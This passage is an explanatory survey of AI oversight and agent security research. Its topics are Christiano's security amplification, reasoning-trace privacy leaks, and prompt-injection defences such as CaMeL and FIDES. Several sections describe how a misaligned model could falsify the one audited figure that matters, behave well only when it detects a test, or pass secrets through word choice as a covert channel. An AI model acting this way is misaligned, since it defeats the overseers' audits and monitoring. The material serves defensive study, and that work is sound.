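A worker might still produce the phrase by accident while paraphrasing. Christiano answered that workers can choose their wording partly at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase to appear. Instead of writing the phrase directly, the attacker must create a situation in which cautious workers are likely to say it themselves. This defence depends on the phrase being rare. If the phrase "one more" made a worker fail, it would soon turn up in ordinary work, and Christiano conceded that such a worker is too insecure to use as a starting point.

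Splitting text into words doesn't protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, one that persuades people more than it should, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano suggested judging it abstractly, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] and opening the pointers only as far as necessary. By his test, an argument persuaded someone for bad reasons if that person, on learning exactly how they came to accept it, would think they should not have been persuaded. In that case, either a single step was misleading, and workers can split it further, or the sequence of steps was misleading as a whole.

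Some judgments may be impossible to break into smaller steps. A person may react immediately to a question without being able to explain the reaction, and an attacker could make the decision depend on one such reaction that is badly mistaken. Christiano proposed asking the question in many randomly varied forms and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. He admitted that his discussion of all these cases was informal, and that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security.

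### The complexity argument

In a later version, Christiano tried to say more exactly why splitting should help. Suppose every query has a measurable complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single worker, and let k⁰ be the complexity of the most basic questions, which nobody can split further. The scheme needs

kᴬ > k⁰.

The group splits any question of complexity kᴬ or higher into basic questions below kᴬ, so each worker receives only questions too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one worker. Developers can then build a group out of such groups and raise the threshold again.

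Christiano defined complexity by imagining that someone asks him to pick a query at random. He might type a random string, ask about an event in his life, or use any other strategy that is not actively malicious. Half of the time, he picks a random query and then picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces query Q, its complexity is

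k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the average number of random queries a searcher has to draw to find it.

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it could have come from enough other parents. Take the subquestion "When did [a] happen?" It might arise from asking whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Call the subquestion Q′, its possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and the number of subquestions per parent N. The random process can reach Q′ by deciding to pick a subquestion (probability 1/2), drawing one of the parents, and then choosing Q′ from that parent's N subquestions (probability 1/N). Therefore

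µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Suppose each question has N subquestions. If the actual parent has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents, then the subquestion's probability, µ(Q′), is greater than the parent's, and the subquestion is simpler. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

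If there are 100 equally likely parents, each with a complexity of 40 bits, the subquestion's complexity is at most about 38.4 bits. With only 10 parents, the bound is about 41.7 bits, so the subquestion is not guaranteed to be simpler than its parent. In the charity's case, "What price does [page] list?" discards a lot because it could come from thousands of purchasing decisions, while a subquestion that copies out the whole bid discards almost nothing.

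The derivation is sound, but Christiano said there was "no way" that his definition of complexity was the right one. The derivation also covers only the subquestions passed down the tree. The white text reaches the charity's root in an answer passed up the tree, so a limit on questions alone would miss it.

### How small is small enough?

Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible queries would contain no attacks and that a set of 10³⁰ would contain some, but he did not know where between these sizes attacks would begin. Identifying one message out of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, and one out of 10³⁰ about 100 bits. The researcher William Saunders converted the two figures into more familiar quantities.

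| Kind of message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The allowance for typical English is larger because context makes most words predictable. An attacker has no reason to write predictably, so the two-word figure is safer to use. By that measure, "not playing solitaire" takes about 40 bits, too many for the smaller set, while a whole-pound price of up to £1,000,000 takes 20 bits and fits.

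The lower guess has some basis in what people could check. One person inventing a query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. Christiano thought that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which makes the equivalent of 100 million random queries feasible. But such a search cannot establish that no attack exists. Even in a random sample of 100 million, an attack with a probability of one in 100 million would fail to appear 37 percent of the time. The searchers also have to recognise an attack when they see one. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that testers find only the kinds of weakness that their own abilities allow, and that there may be catastrophic failures no human would recognise. Christiano replied that he had a plausible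 approach but nothing close to a solution.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders noticed that people were using "amplification" for schemes with two quite different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and accepts requests in ordinary language. Ought's workers, who had 15 minutes at a computer, fit this description. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a small, finite set. This restriction applies to the answers that come back from subquestions as well as to the original question, so it also blocks the route that the white text took. The overseer can pass along anything else only as an unopened pointer.

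Because the set of inputs is finite, developers could show a person every message in it, record each response, and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries per person per year, 500 people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in one year. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could perform a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

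This makes the low-bandwidth scheme much less like ordinary human reasoning. Saunders described it as people working out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learning that reasoning. Somebody would have to know in advance how to split tasks, including difficult philosophical questions, into tiny pieces both safely and competently. A high-bandwidth overseer could work on some of these problems as they arose. But one corrupted high-bandwidth worker can easily corrupt others, and a larger tree has more workers who could be the first to be corrupted.

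Saunders warned against combining the attractions of the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions. The high-bandwidth version is easy to picture and could run today, but Christiano's confidence that his approach would stay safe as AI improved applied mainly to the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after drawing this distinction.

### A limit on reading that serves integrity

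Christiano did not sort his aims into confidentiality and integrity, so classing them is an inference, as it was for Ought's taxonomy. The danger he described, a text that corrupts its reader and then the conclusion, is a danger to integrity. His mechanism still resembles a secrecy rule, because it restricts what a worker may read, and the 5-bit condition even requires that someone who sees a subquestion be unable to guess its parent. A designer who wanted to hide the charity's plans from a leaf would ask for much the same thing.

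The charity's two mishaps show the difference. The £50,000 spending limit is a number below a million, so it fits in a 27-bit message. A low-bandwidth tree could pass it to the web-reading leaf without breaking any rule, since nobody expects such a number to turn the leaf against the charity. The charity's secret would still leak. The supplier's web page is public, but a low-bandwidth overseer is not allowed to read it because of what the white text could do.

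Biba's rule against reading less trusted data has the same purpose, but it restricts data by trustworthiness, while Christiano's limit restricts messages by size and complexity. A low-bandwidth overseer is therefore allowed to read a price that a hostile supplier chose, but not the charity's own audited accounts in full. In this respect the limit is closer to Clark and Wilson's rule C5, which requires correct handling of every possible value. A set of 10⁸ messages is small enough that people could, with great effort, check every one.

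### Skills that do not split

People who translate well from French can't fully explain how they do it. Their knowledge lies in brain connections that respond to the kind of input they learned from, which is sentences in context. If no worker may read a whole sentence, the tree cannot use that knowledge. Wei Dai suggested this example, and Christiano accepted it. He proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and tolerate worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to suggest only looking the words up in a dictionary. He cared whether enough copies of such an impoverished worker could still become arbitrarily capable by making good use of outside information, including human expertise.

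Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), argued that losing tacit knowledge would affect safety as well as skill. Roughly, a corrigible assistant tries to be helpful and keeps its user in control. People rely on tacit knowledge to do this, because they have to work out what a request means and what the requester would object to. A worker trained on fragments would read ambiguous sentences literally without noticing the ambiguity. The system could try to learn what it lacks from human experts, but that brings back the original dilemma, because large questions might corrupt the experts and small ones would not draw out what they know.

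In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished mistakes from disloyalty. If a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked into a bank without realising that the user would disapprove, he would count this as a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it. He wanted to rule out incorrigible behaviour reliably, and he expected mistakes to become rarer as the system became more capable.

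Christiano sketched how a tree of workers might translate a sentence. Workers would divide the sentence in two at every possible point, ask for the likely meanings of each part, and ask how plausible each combination of meanings was. They could search a database for similar constructions, then express the most plausible meaning in the other language. Wei Dai replied that this relies on the workers' knowledge of linguistics. If the field lacks an important concept, every worker lacks it, and when a customer returns a bad translation, there is no obvious way to find which part of the enormous tree caused the error. He added that machine learning could already translate from examples but had not learned to apply linguistic theory, so translating through small steps might be harder to learn than translating directly. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on his method. He called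 the original post "a reasonable but not decisive objection", and Wei Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

In a note he later added to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason there. He may have had in mind what he elsewhere called a "tight impossibility argument", which he credited to Wei Dai, that low-bandwidth oversight cannot reach skills that work only on familiar kinds of input. The argument does not undermine the integrity aim, but losing those skills is the kind of loss that Clarkson and Schneider call suppression.

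### Arguments that survive every inspection

Christiano himself raised another difficulty, which is that a false argument might convince a worker and still seem convincing when others examine an abstract account of how that worker came to accept it. It might also seem convincing to those who examine that examination, and so on without end. If such an argument exists, security amplification reaches a ceiling, because no number of rounds could make attacking the system harder than finding that argument.

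He had great trouble imagining a plausible example. He also wondered whether the argument should be called an attack, since anyone who still accepts a conclusion after such scrutiny seems to accept it for reasons they endorse. This reply is weaker when the same model does the arguing and the checking. Suppose the model gives too much weight to any claim that comes with a citation. It may accept a false claim because of its citation, then judge that acceptance reasonable for the same reason. Adding more levels of checking does not expose the flaw, because every level has it.

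### Well-behaved workers in a badly behaved group

The tree could still do harm even if every part of the complexity argument held, because the argument assumes that a group of cooperative workers will itself be cooperative. In the discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano said that it need not be: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned."

His example has two subquestions that look innocent. A worker asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is bound to be imperfect, and the tree searches for whatever scores highest on it, which could include keeping the user from correcting the description. In the charity's case, one worker might report that the charity wants the lowest price, and another that the way to get it is to show the supplier a forged offer from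 a competitor. Both workers have answered accurately without reading anything hostile, and with bounded context neither may see enough to notice the problem.

Christiano's remedy was to ask instead what the system should do given a best guess about the user's values. Someone answering that question would remember that the guess may be wrong and that finding out more has value. He thought people would need to understand which kinds of search are dangerous, and that being sensible would not be enough. He also worried that ideas or habits that spread well within the group could take it over, and hoped to prevent this by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups. Clark and Wilson's rule C2 addresses a similar problem by requiring someone to certify that each procedure works correctly, but certifying the forged-offer tree would mean judging the combination of questions as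 well as each answer.

### Recursive language models

Christiano thought his claims were easy to test. A person could play the part of every worker, and researchers could check whether decisions made through pointers were as good as decisions made directly. They could also pick an idea and see whether the person could decide questions without encountering it, even when someone else chose inputs to make that difficult. He had spent some time on meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about the claims, though he was unsure that it was a practical way to automate programming.

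Nobody appears to have published such a test of security amplification in 2025 or 2026, although *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* was still cited in November 2025. Researchers have meanwhile built systems with a similar structure for a different purpose. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes one for handling inputs too long for a model to read at once. Software stores the long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the root model only its length, a short extract from the beginning and a way to access the rest. The root model writes code to examine the prompt and can call further copies of the model on parts of it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the method with two other models, reports that it greatly improved results on a difficult long-text benchmark in the original experiments. In the reproduction, the models also made redundant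 calls, took a long time to respond and generated far more text.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. This is bounded context, but the aim is again to make models more capable.

Such systems hide text behind pointers but don't limit how much of it a call may read after opening one. An attacker who writes the beginning of the prompt can even put white text or a magic phrase into the extract that the root always sees. These systems are high-bandwidth in Saunders's sense, and their success on long documents is no evidence that attacks on them are harder to find. But they would make Christiano's second test easy to run. A researcher could give a model a harmless trigger phrase, let an opponent hide it anywhere in a long document, and count how often it changed the final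 answer, first with unlimited messages and then with messages of 100 and 27 bits.

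## What harm can follow if a reasoning step learns too much?

Christiano limited what workers read because a text might corrupt them. A designer could also impose this limit because accurate, harmless-looking information can do damage once a step has it. The step might disclose something somebody is entitled to keep private, as when the charity's leaf typed the £50,000 limit into the supplier's search box. Or the step might be misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and use what it has learned to misbehave more effectively. Researchers have measured disclosure in some detail since 2025, but the worry about misaligned steps still rests mostly on argument.

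### Private data in reasoning traces

Developers often assume that a model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, stays private. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 13 openly available models. They invented 20 people, each with 26 pieces of personal data, such as age and health conditions. The models, acting as personal assistants, had to decide whether to share a given item in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, which makes 4,160 questions. The researchers also prompted the models to write placeholders instead of personal data in the trace.

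The reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Private data appeared in 19 to 78 percent of their traces, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 complied best, but it used a placeholder in only about 5 percent of its traces. The researchers read 100 leaking traces and found that in about three-quarters of the leaks, the model simply recalled the data. For example, a model asked whether to share someone's age writes down the age before reasoning about whether to share it.

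A reasoning trace does harm only if someone else sees it, but models do not reliably keep reasoning out of their answers. Reasoning leaked into 5.6 percent of answers on average, and into 26.4 percent for a model called s1. In about a quarter of cases, attackers who tried to extract the trace obtained at least one more private item than those who tried to extract the prompt. When Green and colleagues lengthened the traces of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, privacy in the answers improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12.

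They then used software to replace every private item in the trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, the models shared 8 percentage points fewer of the items they should have shared, and their privacy score rose by only 3 points. Privacy did not improve at all for DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, apparently because they took the data from the prompt, which still contained it.

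Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested how well a rule protects private data when there is no other safeguard. An assistant, for example one at a hospital, had three invented records in its instructions, one belonging to the logged-in user and two to other people, and a rule against disclosing other people's data in any form. When users asked outright for someone else's social security number and diagnosis, the larger version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 4 percent of cases. When users offered a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, it disclosed protected data in 95 percent of cases.

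Some models did much better, and Gemma 4 31B disclosed nothing in either test, so a rule in the prompt can help. But with reasoning switched off, even this model correctly told users in 96 percent of cases whether the other person was older than them. A filter that searches answers for names and numbers would miss that disclosure, because the answer is a single word.

A refusal can also disclose a secret. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on refused to answer for 75 percent of the people who had one and 25 percent of those who did not. If the two groups were equally large, a refusal would raise the probability of a diagnosis from 50 to 75 percent. The model read the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so its public output depended on the secret, which noninterference forbids.

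Some replies in this experiment also leaked protected data only in the reasoning trace. The share ranged from 3 to 49 percent of complete replies across the models, and an extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the trace made no significant difference. Otroshi Shahreza then removed the other person's record from the conversation but left the earlier trace in place. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the removed record in 8 of 57 such conversations, although most of the other models almost never did. A reasoning tree has the same weakness if its steps pass their traces upwards along with their answers.

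### Withholding a secret, or asking a step to keep it

A step that never received a secret cannot reveal it, however badly it behaves. Its output is f(q, r), where q is everything it receives and r stands for the model's random choices. If neither depends on the secret x, noninterference holds for every f, including that of a step that would betray the charity if it could. A step that receives the secret with an instruction to keep it has the output f(q, x, r), so whether noninterference holds depends on f. The experiments above measured f only for particular models and requests, so they cannot rule out that an untried request would reveal the secret.

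The guarantee requires q to be independent of the secret. If the charity's root asks the web-reading leaf "Is £49,500 close to the most we can pay?", the question carries information about the limit without stating it. (Bell–LaPadula's write rule prevents this by barring the root from asking anything.) The leaf must also have no other route to the secret, such as a tool that opens the charity's files or a model trained on them. It may still guess the limit from public information, but no better than an outsider could.

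Some step usually needs access to the secret, so the designer also needs a way to control what information gets out. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) compared rules in the prompt with controls outside the model. One prompt-based defence required the agent to follow a strict procedure for checking identity and consent before it released anything. Under the attacks that earlier researchers had used to develop the procedure, the agent leaked 1.9 to 3.0 percent of sensitive items. Under three new attacks, it leaked 43.8 to 75.6 percent. The new attacks presented the disclosure as ordinary work, so the agent did not classify it as a request for information and never began the procedure. In one of them, the agent revealed the true records without writing anything secret, by deleting the false ones from a shared page.

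Their alternative, FlowSeal, puts the controls in software that the attacker cannot communicate with. The software labels each sensitive record with its owner, tracks which records the agent has read, and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". With these controls, the agent leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items across eight sets of attacks. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the most useful prompt-based defence.

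Shim and colleagues prove that, under FlowSeal, protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. This is a large exception because the checker is itself a language model that has seen the secrets, although it has one narrow job and never takes part in the conversation. Without the checker, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks when every message to an unknown recipient was blocked, and it leaked 24.9 percent of sensitive items under one of the new attacks when every such message was allowed. FlowSeal also often withholds data it could share. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent delivered the data only 32.7 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 86 percent for the prompt-based defences tested. The threat model assumes that nobody uses prompt injection, so these figures are weak evidence of how FlowSeal would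 perform if the agent read hidden instructions, such as white text on a web page.

Withholding the secret removes the need for a checker, but it only works if the task doesn't require the secret. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 37 tasks in payments, flight booking and shopping. An agent that never saw any private data completed 35 percent of them. It could recommend a product, for instance, but could not pay for a flight without a card number. The researchers then used a screener to decide which private data mattered to each action and mask the rest. If the user refused every request to use private data, the agent completed 40 or 43 percent of the tasks, depending on which screener was used. It could complete more if the user agreed.

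Splitting a task among several steps does not by itself withhold information from any of them. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 sensitive items and needed three of them. Single agents put unneeded items into their final output in 43.2 percent of runs, while teams of a coordinator and workers did so in 27.2 percent. But the agents in these teams sent one another unneeded items in 68.8 percent of runs.

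The internal figure needs careful interpretation because it counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even if the data never left the system. A single agent has no other agents to share with, although it too has seen everything. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that only the final outputs allow a fair comparison. The models are also old by now. Still, these coordinators habitually gave workers far more information than they needed, which is the problem bounded context has to overcome. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports a related pattern in conversations between agents. Among the seven models that held the private data, those that completed more of the task tended to leak more, and the Llama models leaked least and completed least. Oversharing may partly be a side effect of helpfulness.

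### What a misaligned step could do with knowledge

The steps described so far cause harm by mistake or because they are tricked. A misaligned step would have its own use for information, possibly including what its work is for, whether anyone is testing it, and what the other steps have said.

A model that knows the purpose of its work can sabotage it with less risk of being caught. Suppose a misaligned model adds up 1,000 columns of figures, one of which decides a large contract, and auditors recheck a random 1 percent of its answers. If the model knows which column matters, it can falsify that one alone and run a 1 percent risk of discovery. If it doesn't know, it can falsify one at random, which will almost always be the wrong one, or falsify all 1,000, which gives the auditors a more than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one false answer. Withholding the purpose makes it much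 harder for the model to falsify the column that matters without being caught, although it doesn't make the model more honest.

This protection is weaker when the material reveals the purpose. A leaf that reads the supplier's accounts can easily infer that somebody is considering buying from the supplier. The protection is weaker still if the model would do damage at random.

A model that knows when it is being tested can behave well during the test and badly afterwards, so good test results may overstate how well it will behave in use. Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a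 group of people scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested.

Neither study shows that smaller contexts would prevent this. Needham and colleagues found that models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats. Agent transcripts tend to be longer, so the extra context may give models more clues, but they also differ from chats in many other ways. Isolating the effect of context would require showing a model the same tests and real tasks twice, once whole and once in pieces.

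There is a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Suppose that tests and real tasks are equally common, and let d measure how much the texts a step receives in tests differ from those it receives in real use, with 0 for no difference and 1 for no overlap at all. (Statisticians call d the total variation distance.) No step, however clever, can tell the two apart with a success rate above

(1 + d) / 2.

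With d = 0.8 the limit is 90 percent, and with d = 0.2 it is 60 percent. If the same procedure cuts tests and real tasks into pieces, d can only fall or stay the same, because anything that can be worked out from a piece can also be worked out from the whole. So bounded context cannot help a perfect detector. Nobody seems to have measured how far d falls in practice. One invented company name or suspiciously tidy number could survive the cutting and reveal the test to the leaf that receives it. A real model is also not a perfect detector, and it might spot an oddity more easily when nothing else is on the page.

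Fragments such as "What is 300 × 5,019?" may look like test questions even in real use. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might then behave well all the time, but relying on this in a safety case would be rash.

A misaligned model can lie more consistently if it knows what other steps have said. If the charity asks two separate calls for the same total, and each picks a false figure at random from 1,000 plausible ones, they will agree one time in 1,000. If the second call can read the first one's answer, they can agree every time. The same reasoning supports secrecy between copies of a debater. But two calls to the same model might pick the same false figure without any contact, because they share its tendencies. Designers also cannot assume the separation works, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents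 had exchanged messages.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives data to someone else's program and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data on. The program could keep a copy until its owner next runs it, or write to a file that its owner can read. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services or use a covert channel, such as the load it puts on the machine. Lampson concluded that a confined program must not be able to store information between calls, and that any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. For the remaining channels, he proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes out.

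In a reasoning tree, ordinary wording can serve as a covert channel. Suppose the leaf that reads the audited accounts can describe the supplier's finances as "sound", "solid", "healthy" or "stable". A choice among four synonyms carries two bits. If the root repeats the word in its next question to the web-reading leaf, that leaf receives two bits about the confidential accounts, and a reviewer who reads every message sees nothing wrong. With 1,024 acceptable phrasings per answer, two answers could encode any whole-pound figure up to £1,000,000. The order of a list or the time taken to reply could carry more information.

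The charity can narrow these channels as Lampson suggested. If the root accepts only "sound" or "unsound" and receives every reply after the same delay, the only signal left is the answer itself, which restricting the form of the reply cannot remove.

A code of this kind needs a sender and a receiver that both use it, though they need not have planned it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work that hidden signalling between agents sometimes emerges by accident when developers reward the wrong thing. Steering a step requires no cooperation from it. The supplier's white text worked on a leaf and a root that were both trying to do their jobs. A plain sentence could mislead an honest root, but a covert code would normally have no effect, because the root is not looking for a message in the choice between "solid" and "stable".

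A designer who trusts the receiving step can therefore protect its conclusions mainly by controlling what it openly reads. Secrecy between steps that may be cooperating is harder to ensure, because any detail that one step can vary and the other can observe could carry a signal. Honest steps can also leak information through such details, as happened with Qwen3's refusals. Recent defences for agents are not presented as solutions to this problem. Shim and colleagues exclude side channels such as network traffic analysis. Girrens and Wang (2026), whose *SPA* design labels data for both secrecy and trust, exclude side channels that lie beneath the software they rely on.

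### A step that cannot see the whole

The main objection to withholding a task's purpose is that an honest step also needs it to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a manager at the charity wants to silence whoever wrote the private complaints. One leaf compares the complaints' writing style with some old letters, another looks up an address, and a third drafts a stern note about defamation. Each could do its part in good faith, and any of them might have refused if it had known about the rest of the plan.

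Hagag and colleagues tested whether this happens by giving harmful requests to a single agent and to teams of agents in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a programming environment. They recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused later, or went ahead. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o. In the browser, the single agent refused 75 percent of the requests at the planning stage. When a coordinator divided the work among two to four specialists, each limited to certain kinds of action, the refusal rate at that stage fell to between 40 and 45 percent. The teams completed 27 to 38 percent of the harmful tasks, compared with 10 percent for the single agent. They also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the problem.

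The specialists' narrow view cannot fully explain the drop in refusals, because refusals fell at the planning stage, where the coordinator still saw the entire request. The specialists' isolation better explains why they rarely stopped what the coordinator had let through. Delegation alone was not the cause either, because a coordinator with a single general-purpose helper refused more often than the agent working alone. Hagag and colleagues suggest that no agent in a specialist team takes responsibility for judging the task from beginning to end.

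The effect varied by environment and model. In programming, planning refusals fell even further, but specialists then refused about a third of the requests themselves, so seeing only part of a task did not always hide the harm. On the desktop the effect was small, with a difference of two completed tasks between the single agent and the worst specialist team, and there were only 44 harmful tasks. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful tasks under any arrangement, while a weaker model, Qwen3-VL, went from 9 to 40 percent.

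Giving agents more information made them safer in some arrangements but not in others. Browser agents that worked without a coordinator and could all see the full goal refused 78 percent of requests at the planning stage and completed only 7 percent. But when specialists under a coordinator received the complete history of everyone's actions and reasoning, they completed about as many harmful tasks as before. Shared memory made agents consistently safer in only one of the six combinations of environment and team structure in which the researchers tried it. Knowing the goal from the start may help more than receiving a long record of everyone's actions, but this is uncertain because the teams without a coordinator also differed in other ways.

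Hagag and colleagues did not test the obvious fix, a separate monitor that reads the whole request and can stop the work. The monitor would restore the missing judgement without telling each specialist what its work is for. But it would also hold all the knowledge that a misaligned step could exploit, so it would make sense only if the developers had better reason to trust the monitor than the steps it watches.

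## Does isolation stop untrusted text from steering an agent's actions?

An AI agent can call tools that do things such as send email or move money, so a prompt injection can trigger a payment. Designers have begun to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, to check each action with ordinary software, or both. These methods stop nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but they often block legitimate tasks too, and few people have tested them against an attacker who knows how they work.

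### One model plans and another reads

Suppose the charity tells an assistant, "Find the price on the supplier's web page and email it to our treasurer." An ordinary agent loads the page into the same context as the request and then decides what to do. If the page contains an instruction in white text to send the audited accounts to the supplier, the agent reads it just before deciding.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes it as a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, and a quarantined model that reads the data and returns values but cannot call tools. In the charity's case, the privileged model sees only the request. It tells ordinary software to fetch the page, have the quarantined model extract the price, and email the result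 to the treasurer. The software can store the page and the price under names, which the privileged model uses without seeing the contents, much like Christiano's pointers. If the white text takes over the quarantined model, the treasurer may receive a false price, but the accounts stay where they are.

The pattern protects the choice of tools better than it protects the data passed to them. Suppose the charity asks the assistant to send the accounts to the credit agency whose address is on the supplier's page. The quarantined model could return an address that the attacker controls. The plan would then run as written and deliver the accounts to the attacker.

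CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a program before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If the policy allows confidential documents to go only to addresses the user supplied, the interpreter blocks the email to the address from the web page.

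*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model choose one action at a time. FIDES gives every message a secrecy label and a trust label. A result from a company database might be labelled secret and trusted, while a result from the web might be labelled public and untrusted. The model's context takes the highest secrecy of anything in it and the lowest trust, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. Software checks the labels before each tool call, so a model that has read a stranger's email may be unable to send messages outside the company.

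FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would change the context's label, which keeps the planner's trust level from falling unnecessarily. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. This is enough for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, such as emailing the supplier's price, which the same sequence of tool calls solves whatever the data are. But a planner that has to complete today's items on a to-do list must find out what they are. In that case, it can query a quarantined model that answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and a policy may endorse an answer that narrow.

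| Design | What the model that chooses actions reads | What stays out of its context | Check before a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | The request and the names of stored values | Untrusted text and the values extracted from it | No check on where values came from |
| CaMeL | The request, and censored error messages if a plan fails | Untrusted text and the values extracted from it | The sources and permitted readers of each value |
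| FIDES | The request, trusted results and narrow answers about hidden data | Untrusted results, unless the planner opens them | The secrecy and trust labels |

In all three designs, a model still reads the white text and may obey it. The protection comes from limiting what that model can do afterwards.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Labels protect only the data flows that the software tracks. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted, so the untrusted value can lose its label.

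CaMeL can also leak secrets. It marks a variable as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of the secret, even though the unchanged value reveals the same information. Secrets can also leak through the ordinary software that restarts a failed plan. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

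Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A conversation becomes untrusted when the program sends it untrusted text, and whatever the model then writes, including code, inherits the label. A program can copy a conversation, clear the copy, use it to read a suspicious email and then discard the copy. Programmers can therefore build the dual-LLM pattern themselves or choose a different arrangement.

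The central theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for chance. Suppose the same program runs twice with identical trusted inputs and different untrusted ones. Let μ(y) and μ′(y) be the probabilities that the first and second runs finish with trusted result y. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or the policy may block it. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

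μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and μ′(y) ≤ ω(y) for every y.

If both runs always finish, μ and μ′ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and therefore each other. The untrusted text then has no effect on the trusted result. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities s and s′, μ and μ′ may differ, but only within the limit

½ Σ|μ(y) − μ′(y)| ≤ (s + s′) / 2.

For example, with failure rates of 2 and 4 percent, the left side is at most 3 percent. An attacker may still be able to stop the program from finishing, which threatens availability.

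The proof uses a version of the program that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes untrusted. This version behaves identically in both runs, because it never uses the inputs that differ. It also finishes at least as often as the original, so its results supply ω. Garby and colleagues checked the theorems in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs, and they run their agents on the interpreter they verified.

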